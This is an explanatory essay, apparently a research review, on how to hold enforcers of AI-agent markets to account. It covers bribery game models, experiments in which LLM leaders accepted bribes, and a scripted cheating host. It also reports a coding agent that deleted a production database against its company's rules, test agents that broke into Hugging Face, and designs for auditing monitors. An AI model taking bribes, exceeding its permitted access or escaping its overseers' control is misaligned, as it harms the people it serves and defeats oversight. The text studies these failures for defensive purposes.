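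Suppose a briber plays with four pool punishers, who each contribute 1. The contributions are tripled and shared among all five players, so each receives 2.4. The briber keeps 2.05 after paying its bribe, while each player in a group of five pool punishers earns 1.3. An ordinary free rider, fined 0.7 for each pool punisher, ends with −0.4. If the fine rises tenfold, the free rider ends with −25.6, but the briber still keeps 2.05.

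Peer punishers cannot be bribed in this model. Four of them would fine the briber a total of 2.8, more than the 2.4 it receives. But the fund also fines peer punishers, because they do not pay into it, and large fines can drive them out. Suppose one pool punisher appears among 99 peer punishers. Each peer punisher has a 4 in 99 chance of being in the pool punisher's group and losing a fine of B, so it loses 4B/99 on average. Once B is above about 17, this loss exceeds the 0.7 fee that the pool punisher pays. The pool punisher then earns more than the peer punishers, so others copy it. Once most peer punishers have gone, bribers can spread.

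With a lenient fund, peer punishers make up 93 percent of the population in the long run. With a harsh one, their share falls to 10 percent, while pool punishers make up 35 percent and bribers 19 percent. Abdallah and colleagues then added players who pay into the fund and also fine offenders themselves. The fund does not fine these players, and they make up 96 percent of the population even when the fund is harsh.

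The result depends on the bribe staying at 0.35 no matter how large the fine is. An authority that can impose a larger fine could demand a larger bribe, and a bribe above about 1.1 would leave the briber worse off than a pool punisher. The model is more convincing as a warning against relying on one enforcer than as an argument for small fines.

### When bribes pay for enforcement

Bribes can also give players a reason to become enforcers. *Evolutionary dynamics of cooperation in a population with probabilistic corrupt enforcers* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2019) models a game in which pool punishers collect the bribes themselves and nobody can opt out. A lone honest punisher among four free riders contributes 1, gets back 0.6 and pays 0.5 into the punishment fund, for a loss of 0.9. If it instead takes a bribe of 0.4 from each free rider, it collects 1.6 and gains 0.7 overall, while each free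 rider gains only 0.2. Other players then copy the punisher.

As free riders become rarer, punishers collect fewer bribes. Ordinary contributors, who don't pay the fee, then earn more than punishers and replace them. Without punishers, free riding becomes profitable again and the cycle restarts. If the bribe is only 0.2, a lone punisher collects 0.8 in bribes, which does not cover its loss of 0.9, so free riders take over permanently.

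Liu and colleagues also found stable mixtures of contributors, free riders and punishers, but these seem less realistic because, by their formula, they are stable only if a punisher receives more from a bribe than the free rider pays. In their example, a bribe costs the free rider 0.1 but brings the punisher 0.8. If the two amounts are equal, cooperation can only be intermittent.

Other models make different predictions. *Effects of interconnections among corruption, institutional punishment, and economic factors* (2022) finds that whether bribery lowers contributions depends on how readily contributors and free riders each offer bribes. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) models punishers who free ride without being punished. Small payments from contributors to punishers can destabilise this arrangement and allow honest punishers to spread.

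### AI leaders who take payments

*When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) adapted the bribery game for AI agents and ran it 4,320 times. Five agents played 15 rounds with the same leader throughout, and each received 10 points per round. Each contributed point returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 points to every player. The leader had a separate budget for fines, so punishing did not directly reduce its own points. The fined points left the game.

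When payments were allowed, members could send points to the leader with a short note. An AI leader could accept a payment and still fine the sender, so any leniency was its own choice. The human leaders could not fine a member whose payment they had accepted.

Every agent's goal was to maximise its own earnings. Some leaders had no other instruction, some were also responsible for the group's earnings, and some had to put the group first if the two goals conflicted. All five players normally ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna or Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

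Luna leaders were much easier on free riders who offered to pay. Without disclosure, self-interested leaders fined them 1.8 points on average, compared with 7.7 for free riders who offered nothing. For leaders told to put the group first, the averages were 0.7 and 2.3. Members who paid, contributed nothing and escaped a fine usually did the same in the next round.

A member could lose less by paying a small bribe than by contributing. A member who contributes all 10 points gets some of them back, for a net loss of 3 to 7 points. A free rider who offered nothing to a self-interested leader lost 7.7 points on average, so contributing everything was better if it avoided a fine. But a free rider who paid a one-point bribe and received the average fine of 1.8 points lost only 2.8.

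This comparison does not prove that the payments caused the leniency, because members chose when to offer them and may have made more offers to leaders who were already lenient. Randomly assigning the offers would settle this.

Haiku agents rarely offered bribes, and most Haiku leaders imposed heavier fines on those who did. Even so, under self-interested Haiku leaders, allowing payments without disclosure raised average fines by 26 percent and reduced members' contributions by 16 percent. These leaders also became harsher towards members who offered nothing.

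### What disclosure changed for AI agents

In half the games, all players could see past contributions, fines, offers to the leader, and whether the leader accepted them, but the notes stayed private. The table shows average group earnings per round. A group would earn 50 points if nobody contributed and nobody was fined. If everyone contributed everything, it would earn 125 points on average across the three rates of return.

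| Model and leader's instruction | No payments: hidden / disclosed | Payments allowed: hidden / disclosed | One paying free rider added: hidden / disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, own earnings | 92.5 / 98.4 | 84.7 / 78.5 | 72.2 / 61.2 |
| Luna, also group earnings | 84.8 / 88.6 | 79.7 / 78.5 | 66.7 / 58.5 |
| Luna, group first | 97.2 / 98.3 | 91.8 / 90.0 | 74.7 / 72.1 |
| Haiku, own earnings | 83.3 / 81.8 | 73.7 / 76.5 | 60.7 / 58.0 |
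| Haiku, also group earnings | 75.1 / 74.1 | 72.4 / 73.0 | 60.2 / 56.5 |
| Haiku, group first | 65.6 / 70.0 | 63.2 / 69.0 | 61.5 / 56.2 |

Allowing payments lowered Luna groups' earnings by 5.5 to 8.4 percent without disclosure and by 8.4 to 20.2 percent with it. Comparing these ranges somewhat overstates the harm from disclosure, because Luna groups earned slightly more with disclosure when there were no payments. When payments were allowed, disclosure significantly lowered Luna groups' earnings only under self-interested leaders, where they fell by 7.3 percent.

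With Haiku, payments caused a significant loss only under self-interested leaders. The loss was 11.5 percent without disclosure and 6.6 percent with it. Telling a Haiku leader to put the group first did not help. Without payments or disclosure, groups whose leaders had that instruction earned 65.6 points, compared with 83.3 under self-interested leaders.

### One free rider offering one point

Baltaji and Varshney then replaced one member with a scripted player that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. Luna groups lost 15 to 19 percent of their earnings without disclosure and 20 to 26 percent with it. Haiku groups lost 3 to 18 percent without disclosure and 18 to 24 percent with it.

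A group loses something whenever a member stops contributing, even if nobody else changes their behaviour. Baltaji and Varshney estimated this loss and subtracted it from the total. Without disclosure, the remaining loss was at most 9 percentage points, and Haiku leaders who put the group first avoided it altogether. With disclosure, one free rider did more damage than its missing contributions could explain, by 11 to 17 points for both models under all three instructions.

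### Why publicity can spread bad conduct

Members who see a public record of a corrupt leader's decisions learn that paying the leader works and that contributing goes unrewarded. When one free rider was paying the leader, disclosure roughly halved contributions by ordinary Luna members, except under leaders told to put the group first. Under self-interested leaders, contributions fell from 6.3 points to 3.2, while offers to the leader rose ninefold, from 0.05 points per member per round to just under half a point. Because a single point bought leniency, even this small average could mean that many members were paying.

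Sellers on a classifieds board might see in a public log that competitors who buy premium placement from the board get smaller fines. Honest sellers could then decide that buying placement is a better investment than checking their listings.

With Haiku, ordinary members almost never paid bribes, but disclosure still reduced their contributions by 17 percent under self-interested leaders and by 38 percent under leaders who put the group first. Bribery therefore cannot explain the drop. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that seeing another member free ride is enough to discourage contributions, even if the leader fines that member.

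### Where openness helped

Disclosure helped most clearly in Haiku groups whose leaders were told to put the group first. When payments were allowed but there was no scripted free rider, members contributed 44 percent more with disclosure, and earnings rose by 9.1 percent. Contributions were still low, at 2.8 points out of 10. Disclosure did not significantly harm Luna groups with the same instruction, even when a scripted free rider was making payments.

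Openness may work better when people can act on what they learn. *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019) models two players who each decide whether to give up 0.5 so that the other gains 1. Each pays an umpire 0.2 to fine free riders. A corrupt umpire takes a bribe of 0.2 instead of imposing the fine, which makes free riding profitable. A player can pay 0.1 to check whether the umpire is honest and refuse to play if it is not. The umpire then loses both players' fees.

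Transparency reduces corruption in this model but never eliminates it. If all umpires are honest, checking them wastes money, so players stop. Corrupt umpires then spread unnoticed, followed by free riders. This makes checking worthwhile again, so the corrupt umpires lose their customers and honest ones return. With ten umpires and rare exploration, about 70 percent are honest on average.

Members of Baltaji and Varshney's groups could not leave or replace the leader, so they learned about corruption through disclosure but had no way to stop it. They could only contribute less, offer a bribe of their own, or keep contributing while others did not.

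### Honest enforcement and well-judged fines

Baltaji and Varshney conclude that an enforcer must not let private gain influence its decisions, and that its fines must produce enough cooperation to justify what they cost the group. Luna leaders mostly failed the first requirement, and Haiku leaders often failed the second.

Fined points disappear in this game, so a fine lowers the group's total earnings unless it leads to enough extra contributions. Each extra point contributed adds 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 points to those earnings, depending on the return. Making up for a 6-point fine therefore takes 12 extra points of contributions at the lowest return, 4 at the middle one and 2.4 at the highest. A fine cannot change the scripted free rider's behaviour, so fining it is only worthwhile if the fine persuades other members to contribute more.

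An enforcer needs discretion to reduce a fine that would do more harm than good, but discretion also lets it accept a bribe for leniency. A program that applies fixed fines, like the one in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' simulated market, cannot reduce a fine in return for a bribe, or when the fine would be wasted.

### How far the AI results reach

AI agents also abuse authority in less restricted settings. Seyedin and colleagues observed private deals once a manager's job carried a salary. S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, simulated governments by giving agents roles such as treasury and parliament under three stylised political systems. A language model then searched the transcripts for corruption, such as abuse of authority or trading of favours. When the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found corruption in none of the runs under one system and in 60 percent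 under another. With GPT-5 Mini, the rate ranged from 30 to 75 percent across the three systems.

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where models were capable enough to be corrupt under any system. That exception is doubtful, because the only model with corruption in every run was a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and a larger one from the same family did slightly better. Still, the variation between systems of government suggests that results from one kind of institution may not carry over to another.

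Baltaji and Varshney tested only one kind of institution, which had a permanent leader. Leaders might behave differently if they expected to lose the job or dealt with members running on another model. A Haiku member, for example, might never discover that a Luna leader can be bribed. The instructions were also inconsistent, because even the leaders told to put the group first had a prompt that ended with the goal of maximising their own earnings.

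The experiment also disclosed contributions, offers, the leader's responses and fines together, so it can't show whether members were discouraged by other members' free riding or by the leader's leniency. Muthukrishna and colleagues found that partial and full disclosure affected people differently, so what is published probably matters for agents too. Publishing only the leader's decisions in some games and only the members' contributions in others would show which information is harmful.

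## Who can hold an enforcer to account?

Members of Baltaji and Varshney's groups could see that their leader took bribes, but they could not remove it. A supervisor with power over the leader would help only if the supervisor were honest, and ensuring that would seem to require another supervisor. Economists have found several ways to end this chain, but most fail if supervisors can take bribes too. Some farming communities ended the chain by making guards answer to the people whose water they guarded. In an experiment with AI agents, a record that every organisation checked for itself stopped a cheating host, but the agents did not try to expel the host's agents.

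### Where the chain of supervisors can end

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband sets over his wife. In *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, a Nobel lecture in economics, Hurwicz (2007) took up the question. The rules of a game list the legal moves, but real players can also make illegal ones, such as taking a bribe. In Hurwicz's terms, enforcement succeeds when players find illegal moves less attractive than legal ones. Guards are players too, so honesty has to be the better choice for them as well.

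Hurwicz gives several examples of how this can happen without an endless line of guards:

- **A device does the work.** Spikes at a car park's exit slash the tyres of anyone who leaves the wrong way.
- **Some people are honest.** Hurwicz calls them "intervenors": people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to discipline others.
- **Voters supervise the supervisors.** Police officers guard the citizens, senior officials guard the officers, and the citizens can vote the senior officials out.
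- **Guards form a circle.** Guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.
- **Ambition favours honesty.** In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors. Higher judicial officials, whom nobody had elected, set up a sting because the arrests would help their careers and protect them from blame.

These examples show that the chain can end, but they don't show that it usually does. The circle is the weakest example because Hurwicz assumes that watching a guard makes the guard honest, which is what is in doubt.

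Software that blocks a forbidden action resembles the spikes, but whoever hosts the software can switch it off. An honest AI enforcer would be an intervenor. Developers can at least try to train one, but they have not reliably succeeded yet. The Luna leaders, for example, could be bribed.

### Testing the monitor with planted offences

An enforcer that takes no bribes may still not bother to look for offences. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010) illustrates this with Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, whose job is to count the till every night and tell her whether it matches the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. He can also report a match without counting if the bonus is for that, and a flat wage gives him no reason to count either.

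In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob then has to count the money to know which answer will earn his wage.

Suppose Bob values the effort of counting at $1 and Ann takes money one night in ten. Under Rahman's formula, she pays him $10 for a correct report of missing money and $1.11 for a correct report that nothing is missing. If Bob counts, he earns an average of 0.1 × $10 + 0.9 × $1.11 = $2, or $1 after subtracting his effort. If he never counts and always reports that nothing is missing, he earns 0.9 × $1.11 = $1. If he always reports missing money, he earns 0.1 × $10 = $1. The three choices are equally good for Bob, so counting becomes the best one if Ann raises both payments slightly.

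Many organisations already run such tests. Rahman mentions employers that add images of bombs to airport screeners' X-ray screens, and police departments that set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection for money. A classifieds board could likewise add false laptop listings to an AI enforcer's queue, so that if the enforcer offered to keep quiet about one for money, the offer would go to its auditor.

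The method has three main limits. First, rare tests require large payments. If Ann took money one night in a hundred, she would have to pay $100 for a correct report of it. Second, the monitor must be unable to tell a test from a real case. Third, Rahman acknowledges that the scheme breaks down if someone who knows about the test warns the monitor.

The tester must be honest too, and Ann could avoid paying Bob's wage by lying about whether she took the money. Rahman outlines a version with one monitor and two workers in which all payments pass among those three, so the owner gains nothing by lying about the results and nobody needs to monitor the owner. This version would suit an outside auditor better than a platform that earns fees from the sellers it is testing.

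### When supervisors bribe one another

Bribery is the main weakness of these solutions. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a line of inspectors with no ethical motives. Each one checks the previous inspector and can hide what it finds in exchange for a bribe.

Suppose an inspector faces a $100 fine if a second inspector exposes its misconduct. The first will pay up to $100 for silence, so the second needs a reward of at least $100 to report it. But that reward also makes it profitable to invent an accusation. If a third inspector detects four in five invented accusations, the fine for inventing one must be at least $125. The third inspector then needs a reward of at least $125 to refuse a $125 bribe, and so on. In this simplified example, the sums grow by a quarter at each step and exceed $900 after ten steps.

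No society can keep raising the rewards forever. Eventually the money runs out, and an inspector stops investigating honestly. The inspector before it then has nothing to fear and stops too, and so on back to the first. Strulovici concludes that enforcement depends on some people behaving ethically, as Hurwicz's intervenors do.

The proof assumes that investigations sometimes miss misconduct. In the example, if the third inspector detected every invented accusation, a fine of $100 would be enough and the sums would stop growing. Strulovici also sketches a version in which inspectors who report nothing are also checked, but its proof requires the stronger assumption that investigations uncover less than half of all misconduct. Reliable evidence could therefore help more than adding inspectors.

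### An enforcer that lives off cooperation

In *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020), the community itself holds the enforcer to account, so no further enforcer is needed. Producers decide in each round how much to cooperate, and their cooperation benefits one another and the enforcer. The enforcer can punish a producer who cheats, at some loss to itself. If it does, everyone carries on as before. If it doesn't, all producers stop cooperating for good, and the enforcer loses everything it would have gained from them.

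Suppose ten producers each give the enforcer a benefit of 1 per round, and everyone values a gain in the next round at 0.9 of the same gain now. Future cooperation is then worth 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 90 to the enforcer, so it will give up as much as 90 to carry out a punishment rather than lose that cooperation.

Adding a boycott by the producers to the enforcer's punishment can make the threat weaker. Suppose each unit the enforcer spends makes the offender lose two, so the offender loses 180 when the enforcer spends 90. If the other nine producers also stop cooperating for one round after the offence, the offender and the enforcer each lose 9 × 0.9 = 8.1. The enforcer will then spend only 81.9 on punishment, and the offender's total loss falls to 163.8 + 8.1 = 171.9. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that leaving punishment entirely to the enforcer works best if each unit it spends makes the offender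 lose at least one. If punishment is less effective than that, the community should withdraw some cooperation too. If the community can exclude the offender without hurting the enforcer, it should do that instead.

They also find that a group gains more from appointing an enforcer when the group is large, its members are patient, and punishment is effective. Large organisations can have several levels of enforcers, in which each level punishes the one below and only the top level answers to the community.

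The threat to stop cooperating is hard to carry out. People have to notice that the enforcer has failed, and then stop working with one another even though they would all be better off forgiving it. The threat also works only if the enforcer depends on their cooperation.

For a classifieds board, the equivalent threat is that sellers will leave. Suppose 50 sellers each pay the board $20 a month and would otherwise stay for two more years. If they all left, the board would lose $24,000, so a $5,000 bribe to protect a dishonest seller would not be worth taking. If only the ten sellers who lost business to that seller left, the board would lose $4,800 and would profit from the bribe. Freedom to leave protects sellers well only if those not yet harmed leave too. The AI agents in *The Delegation Dilemma* left only after a centre had exploited them.

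### Guards who answer to the users

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) studied communities that had managed shared water, fisheries and forests for generations. No outside authority enforced their rules from day to day. The people who monitored the resource were either users or guards who answered to the users.

In the huertas, the irrigated farming areas of eastern Spain, guards kept part of the fines they collected, and farmers could dismiss guards who neglected their work. By Strulovici's reasoning, a share of the fines should also tempt guards to accuse innocent farmers. But the farmers watched both the guards and one another, and they had long-established courts for disputes, so if one check failed, others remained.

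Good rules also made it easy for people to monitor each other. Where farmers took turns to use the water, the next farmer in line waited nearby and would notice if the current one took too long. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, the guards were as tempted as everyone else to break the dikes and take water, so all the adult men patrolled together every night until the emergency was over.

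Penalties usually started small and could rise as far as banishment, depending on the seriousness and context of the offence. Ostrom argues that a small fine is enough to remind someone who normally follows the rules, while a large one may cause resentment if that person was in trouble. During the depression of the 1930s, inspectors in the village of Yamanaka said nothing when desperate villagers cut more wood than the rules allowed, and the forest survived.

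*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 studies and found good support for Ostrom's principles, which include accountable monitors, graduated sanctions and quick, low-cost ways to settle disputes between users and officials. These case studies cannot prove that accountability caused communities to manage their resources well, because people who already trust each other may find it easier both to share a resource and to supervise its monitors.

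Everyone in these communities knew who had broken the rules before, an advantage that open markets of AI agents lack. Graduated sanctions lose their force if a re-registered agent counts as a first offender. They would work better for an enforcer that cannot easily change its identity, which could receive a warning for a first wrong decision and be dismissed for repeated ones.

### A host that cheats

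In the first three studies of their simulated town, Hyland-Wood and colleagues used a single honest program to check every action. In Study 4, they tested what happens when the party in charge is dishonest. They randomly assigned the ten agents to three organisations. A and B had three agents each, and C had four, including Anchor, the main offender in the earlier studies. Software was supposed to reject every crime, and agents could report any crime that got through.

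In half the runs, C hosted the town, ran the software that rejected crimes, held the only log and judged every report. In the other half, each organisation ran its own check on a shared record of signed actions. An agent's action took effect only if both of the other organisations approved it. A report succeeded only if both organisations other than the accused's found the crime in the record.

C was honest in half the runs of each kind and cheated in the rest. When it cheated, it let its own agents commit crimes, deleted those crimes from its log, and filed a false accusation against an agent of A or B every four game hours. A script carried out all of this, so the study does not show that an AI host would choose to cheat.

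| Five runs each | Crimes | Complaints upheld | False accusations upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| C hosts honestly | 0 | – | – |
| C hosts and cheats | 71 | 0 of 42 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, C honest | 0 | – | – |
| Shared record, C cheats | 0 | – | 0 of 55 |

Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 of them against C's own agents, who filed 15 of the 42 complaints. The dishonest host therefore failed agents of its own organisation as well as its rivals.

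The zeros for the shared record follow from its design, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. C had no say over its own agents' actions, so its false approvals had no effect. The result also favours technology that the researchers helped design. The study leaves out simpler alternatives, such as a central host whose log the other organisations copy as it grows. Those copies would have exposed the deletions, though they would not have stopped Anchor's crimes.

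Agents of A and B kept reporting crimes even when their reports failed. They filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, as the crimes against them rose from 11 to 21. The researchers had expected them to stop reporting or to strike back at C's agents, but they tried to commit crimes against C's agents about as often as under an honest host. No agent proposed expelling any of C's agents, although the town's rules allowed it.

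Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that current agents cannot be relied on to notice or correct a dishonest host. As in the earlier studies, short runs and the use of a single model limit the evidence. Even when the host was deleting the evidence of crimes, the researchers told all agents in the prompt that the record would prove a reported crime, which gave agents that believed it good reason to keep reporting.

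### What a shared record cannot do

A shared record removes the need to trust one host, but it still requires trust in enough of the organisations that check the record. Under the rules of Study 4, C would have needed help from both A and B to get a crime approved, but only B's help to convict an innocent agent belonging to A.

Other rules have the same kind of weakness. Suppose ten organisations check each action and seven must approve it. Seven colluding organisations can let a forbidden action through, and four can block a lawful one. If all ten had to approve, a forbidden action would need ten colluders, but any single organisation could block a rival's trade. Whatever the threshold, if more than half the organisations collude, they can approve forbidden actions, block lawful ones, or both. One operator might also pose as several organisations, much as fake reviewers do on the public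 registries.

A shared record also cannot establish what an action means. It can prove which agent posted a listing and when, but not whether the listing is true, since an agent can sign a false one.

In the system that Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested, every organisation also receives a copy of every entry, but sellers may not want competitors to see their prices and customers. The researchers did not let the agents attack the record or the software, so the study provides little evidence about how secure either is.

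### Comparing the devices

Most of the other ways to control an enforcer have had little or no testing with AI agents.

| Device | What it requires | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Election and removal | Voters notice abuse and agree on a replacement | Groups seldom replaced their managers; nobody tried to expel the cheater's agents in Study 4 |
| Leaving for another platform | Departures cost the enforcer more than it gains from abuse | Exploited members left, but the centres kept most of the gains |
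| Appeal | The appeal body has its own evidence | No experiment found |
| Divided powers | The separate parties do not collude or make the same mistakes | Separating reporters from the judge reduced abuse by reporters; no test of a corrupt judge found |
| Audit | The enforcer cannot recognise a test or hide evidence | No experiment found |
| Bond posted by the enforcer | An honest party decides when to take it | No experiment found |
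| Shared record | Enough verifiers are honest, and software can recognise the offence | Stopped a scripted cheating host |

The weak results for elections come from votes among agents. The operators could vote instead, since they lose money when an enforcer treats their agents unfairly, but they would need to see how it decides cases. In Study 4, a summary showing that C had upheld all of its own accusations and none of the complaints against its agents would have raised suspicion.

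An appeal would have failed in Study 4 if the appeal body had relied on C's log, because C had deleted the crimes from it. Signed copies of each action, held by the agents involved, would provide independent evidence. Victims whose complaints the enforcer rejects also need a right of appeal. A right limited to punished agents could have corrected the 55 false convictions but not the 42 rejected complaints.

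Dividing powers would prevent any single party from running the checks, keeping the log and judging the reports, as C did. Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes separate bodies to write the rules for AI agents, carry out tasks and judge the results, with deposits that offenders forfeit. The design is untested, and it comes from the foundation developing the blockchain it would run on. The division may also be weaker if all the bodies use the same model. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite Anthropic research which found that agents built on the same model tend to make correlated choices, so a trick that fools the judge might also fool the appeal body.

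An auditor can test an AI enforcer in ways that would be impossible with a human one. For example, the auditor could give a copy of the enforcer the same case a hundred times, changing only the seller's name, to see whether it favours its operator's friends. But the copy must have the same model and instructions as the enforcer in use, and a dishonest operator could supply a copy that doesn't. Publishing the audit is not enough if nobody can act on it, and disclosure has backfired in groups that could not replace their leader.

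A bond gives the enforcer something to lose, and its size should depend on how often abuse is detected. Suppose an enforcer can earn $1,000 by protecting a dishonest seller and has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. The bond must exceed $5,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. But someone has to decide whether the enforcer forfeits the bond, and the enforcer would pay that person up to $5,000 to decide in its favour.

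## Who should sanction AI agents that misbehave?

No single party is well placed to handle every step of sanctioning AI agents. Buyers and rival sellers see most breaches first, but they have a stake in the outcome. Courts are more impartial and can make an operator pay, but only if they can find it. It therefore makes sense to divide the work among several parties who all apply one public standard for what counts as a breach. As of late 2026, EU and US authorities hold companies responsible for what their agents do, but this doesn't help a victim who can't identify the company.

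### Four tasks

Sanctioning an agent involves four tasks, each of which needs something different:

- Noticing a possible breach takes a presence in the market or access to records.
- Judging whether the conduct broke a rule takes evidence, and no interest in the outcome.
- Imposing a sanction takes control over something the offender values, such as money, trades or access.
- Reviewing the decision takes evidence that the first judge does not control.

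The arrangements in earlier sections divide these tasks in very different ways:

| Arrangement | Notices | Judges | Imposes | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer punishment | Any player | The same player | The same player | Nobody |
| Ye and Steinhardt's checked reports | Other agents | A central verifier | The platform | Nobody |
| The cheating host in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' town | Victims and witnesses | The host | The host | Nobody |
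| A lawsuit against an operator | A victim or public authority | A court | The court, through fines and orders | A higher court |

### One standard and many punishers

*What is Law?* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2012) makes the main argument for separating judgment from punishment. It models a community where a public institution classifies conduct as wrongful or not but has no power to punish, so ordinary traders do all the punishing by refusing to trade. Its real examples of law without central force include medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of medieval Europe.

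The model has one seller and two buyers who trade indefinitely. Suppose each buyer pays $300 in advance every month for a refurbished laptop worth $400 to it. An honest delivery costs the seller $160, leaving a profit of $140. If the seller cheats, it spends nothing and the buyer gets nothing of value. Everyone values next month's money at 0.9 of this month's. If only the cheated buyer stays away for a month, the seller loses $140 × 0.9 = $126 in profit, less than the $160 it saved by cheating. If both buyers stay away, it loses $252, which is more than it saved.

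So the second buyer has to join a boycott over a wrong that it did not suffer. The two buyers may not agree that there was a wrong, because each judges a delivery by its own expectations, which the other cannot see. Hadfield and Weingast propose a "common logic", a public standard that a third party applies, such as the common law, village elders or a guild. The first buyer boycotts the seller for two months and announces which standard it is using. The second buyer joins in the second month. After that, everyone expects both buyers to boycott the seller after any delivery that the standard classifies as wrongful.

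The second buyer joins the boycott out of self-interest. If it kept buying, the first would conclude that the standard no longer suited the second and would stop boycotting too, leaving both unprotected. If the seller has a chance to cheat on one delivery in ten, a purchase without boycotts is worth 0.9 × $400 − $300 = $60 on average. If the standard catches a share r of the deliveries the buyer considers wrongful, protection adds $40r a month. The second buyer gives up $60 now for $40r in every later month, which is worth $360r today, so it joins if r is above about 17 percent. The first buyer gives up two months of trade, so it needs r to be above about 35 percent if it is certain the second will follow, and 70 percent if it thinks the chance is one half.

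In this model, rules are general and stable because buyers need allies to enforce them. If a standard protected only the first buyer, the second would have no reason to help. But the rules need to serve only those whose help the boycott requires. As Hadfield and Weingast point out, if two members of the elite could deter the seller alone, the standard could leave out a third buyer who was a peasant. A few large buyers could shape the rules of an agent market in the same way.

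Hadfield and Weingast's solution to free riding depends on having few buyers. In their model, a boycott fails unless every buyer joins, so a buyer who shirks also hurts itself. On a board with a thousand buyers, one agent that kept dealing with a dishonest seller would make no visible difference. The model also assumes that everyone can observe every delivery, and it leaves out buyers who threaten a seller with a false complaint. It therefore supports a shared standard better than it supports leaving all punishment to traders. But central enforcement may not be enough either. According to Econlib, Hadfield and Weingast argue in another paper that a government cannot sustain law without substantial private enforcement.

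### Courts and regulators

Courts and regulators can require a company to hand over its records, pay fines or damages, and change how it works. The company can rewrite its agent's instructions, so these sanctions can work even if punishment doesn't deter the agent itself.

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wants to rely on these existing powers. On 25 September 2026, he rejected the idea that AI agents are independent actors. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson regards human-sounding language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

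The comparison with a tool doesn't always fit. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, against the company's written rules. The agent could do this only because it had found a credential that allowed the deletion. A company can be responsible for the access it leaves open as well as for the instructions it gives. Brinsa also notes that Ferguson's remarks are not law, since no rule, statute or court decision backs them.

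#### Who answered for the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety, according to *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

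The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi (2026) reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards and marketing (*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*).

Powers like these help enforcers notice misbehavior as well as punish it. According to California's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The fines may be trivial for OpenAI. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. The state also wants the company to change its practices and surrender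 any profits from the alleged violations, which could matter far more.

OpenAI both developed and ran these agents, so the case won't settle who is responsible when a customer runs an agent on another company's model. The FTC's decision to set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, suggests that a toolmaker isn't automatically responsible. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC did so partly because the complaint did not allege that the company knew, or had reason to know, that users would break the law.

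#### The position in the EU

On 2 August 2026, most of the EU's AI Act began to apply and the Commission and national authorities gained powers to enforce it, as the European Commission (2026) had announced. The Act does not define "AI agent", but the Commission has confirmed that it covers agents, according to ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026).

The duties fall on companies. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that the transparency rules apply to agents that deal directly with people, and that both the provider of a system and the business deploying it may have obligations. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also consider the risks of using those models in agents. The European Commission says its thinking on agents is preliminary.

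The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act's transparency rules and bans on harmful practices when a system's provider also made the underlying model, while national authorities handle most other systems, according to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A national authority would therefore usually supervise a shopping agent that a retailer builds on another company's model.

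For uses that the EU AI Act classifies as high-risk, an operator may need a way to gather evidence of an agent's behaviour before deploying it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

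#### When the law has nobody to hold

Existing law can be hard to apply even when the company is known. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that US hacking laws are poorly suited to agents because the main statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally. A bill that two senators announced in October would make companies liable when their AI agents hack into other people's systems.

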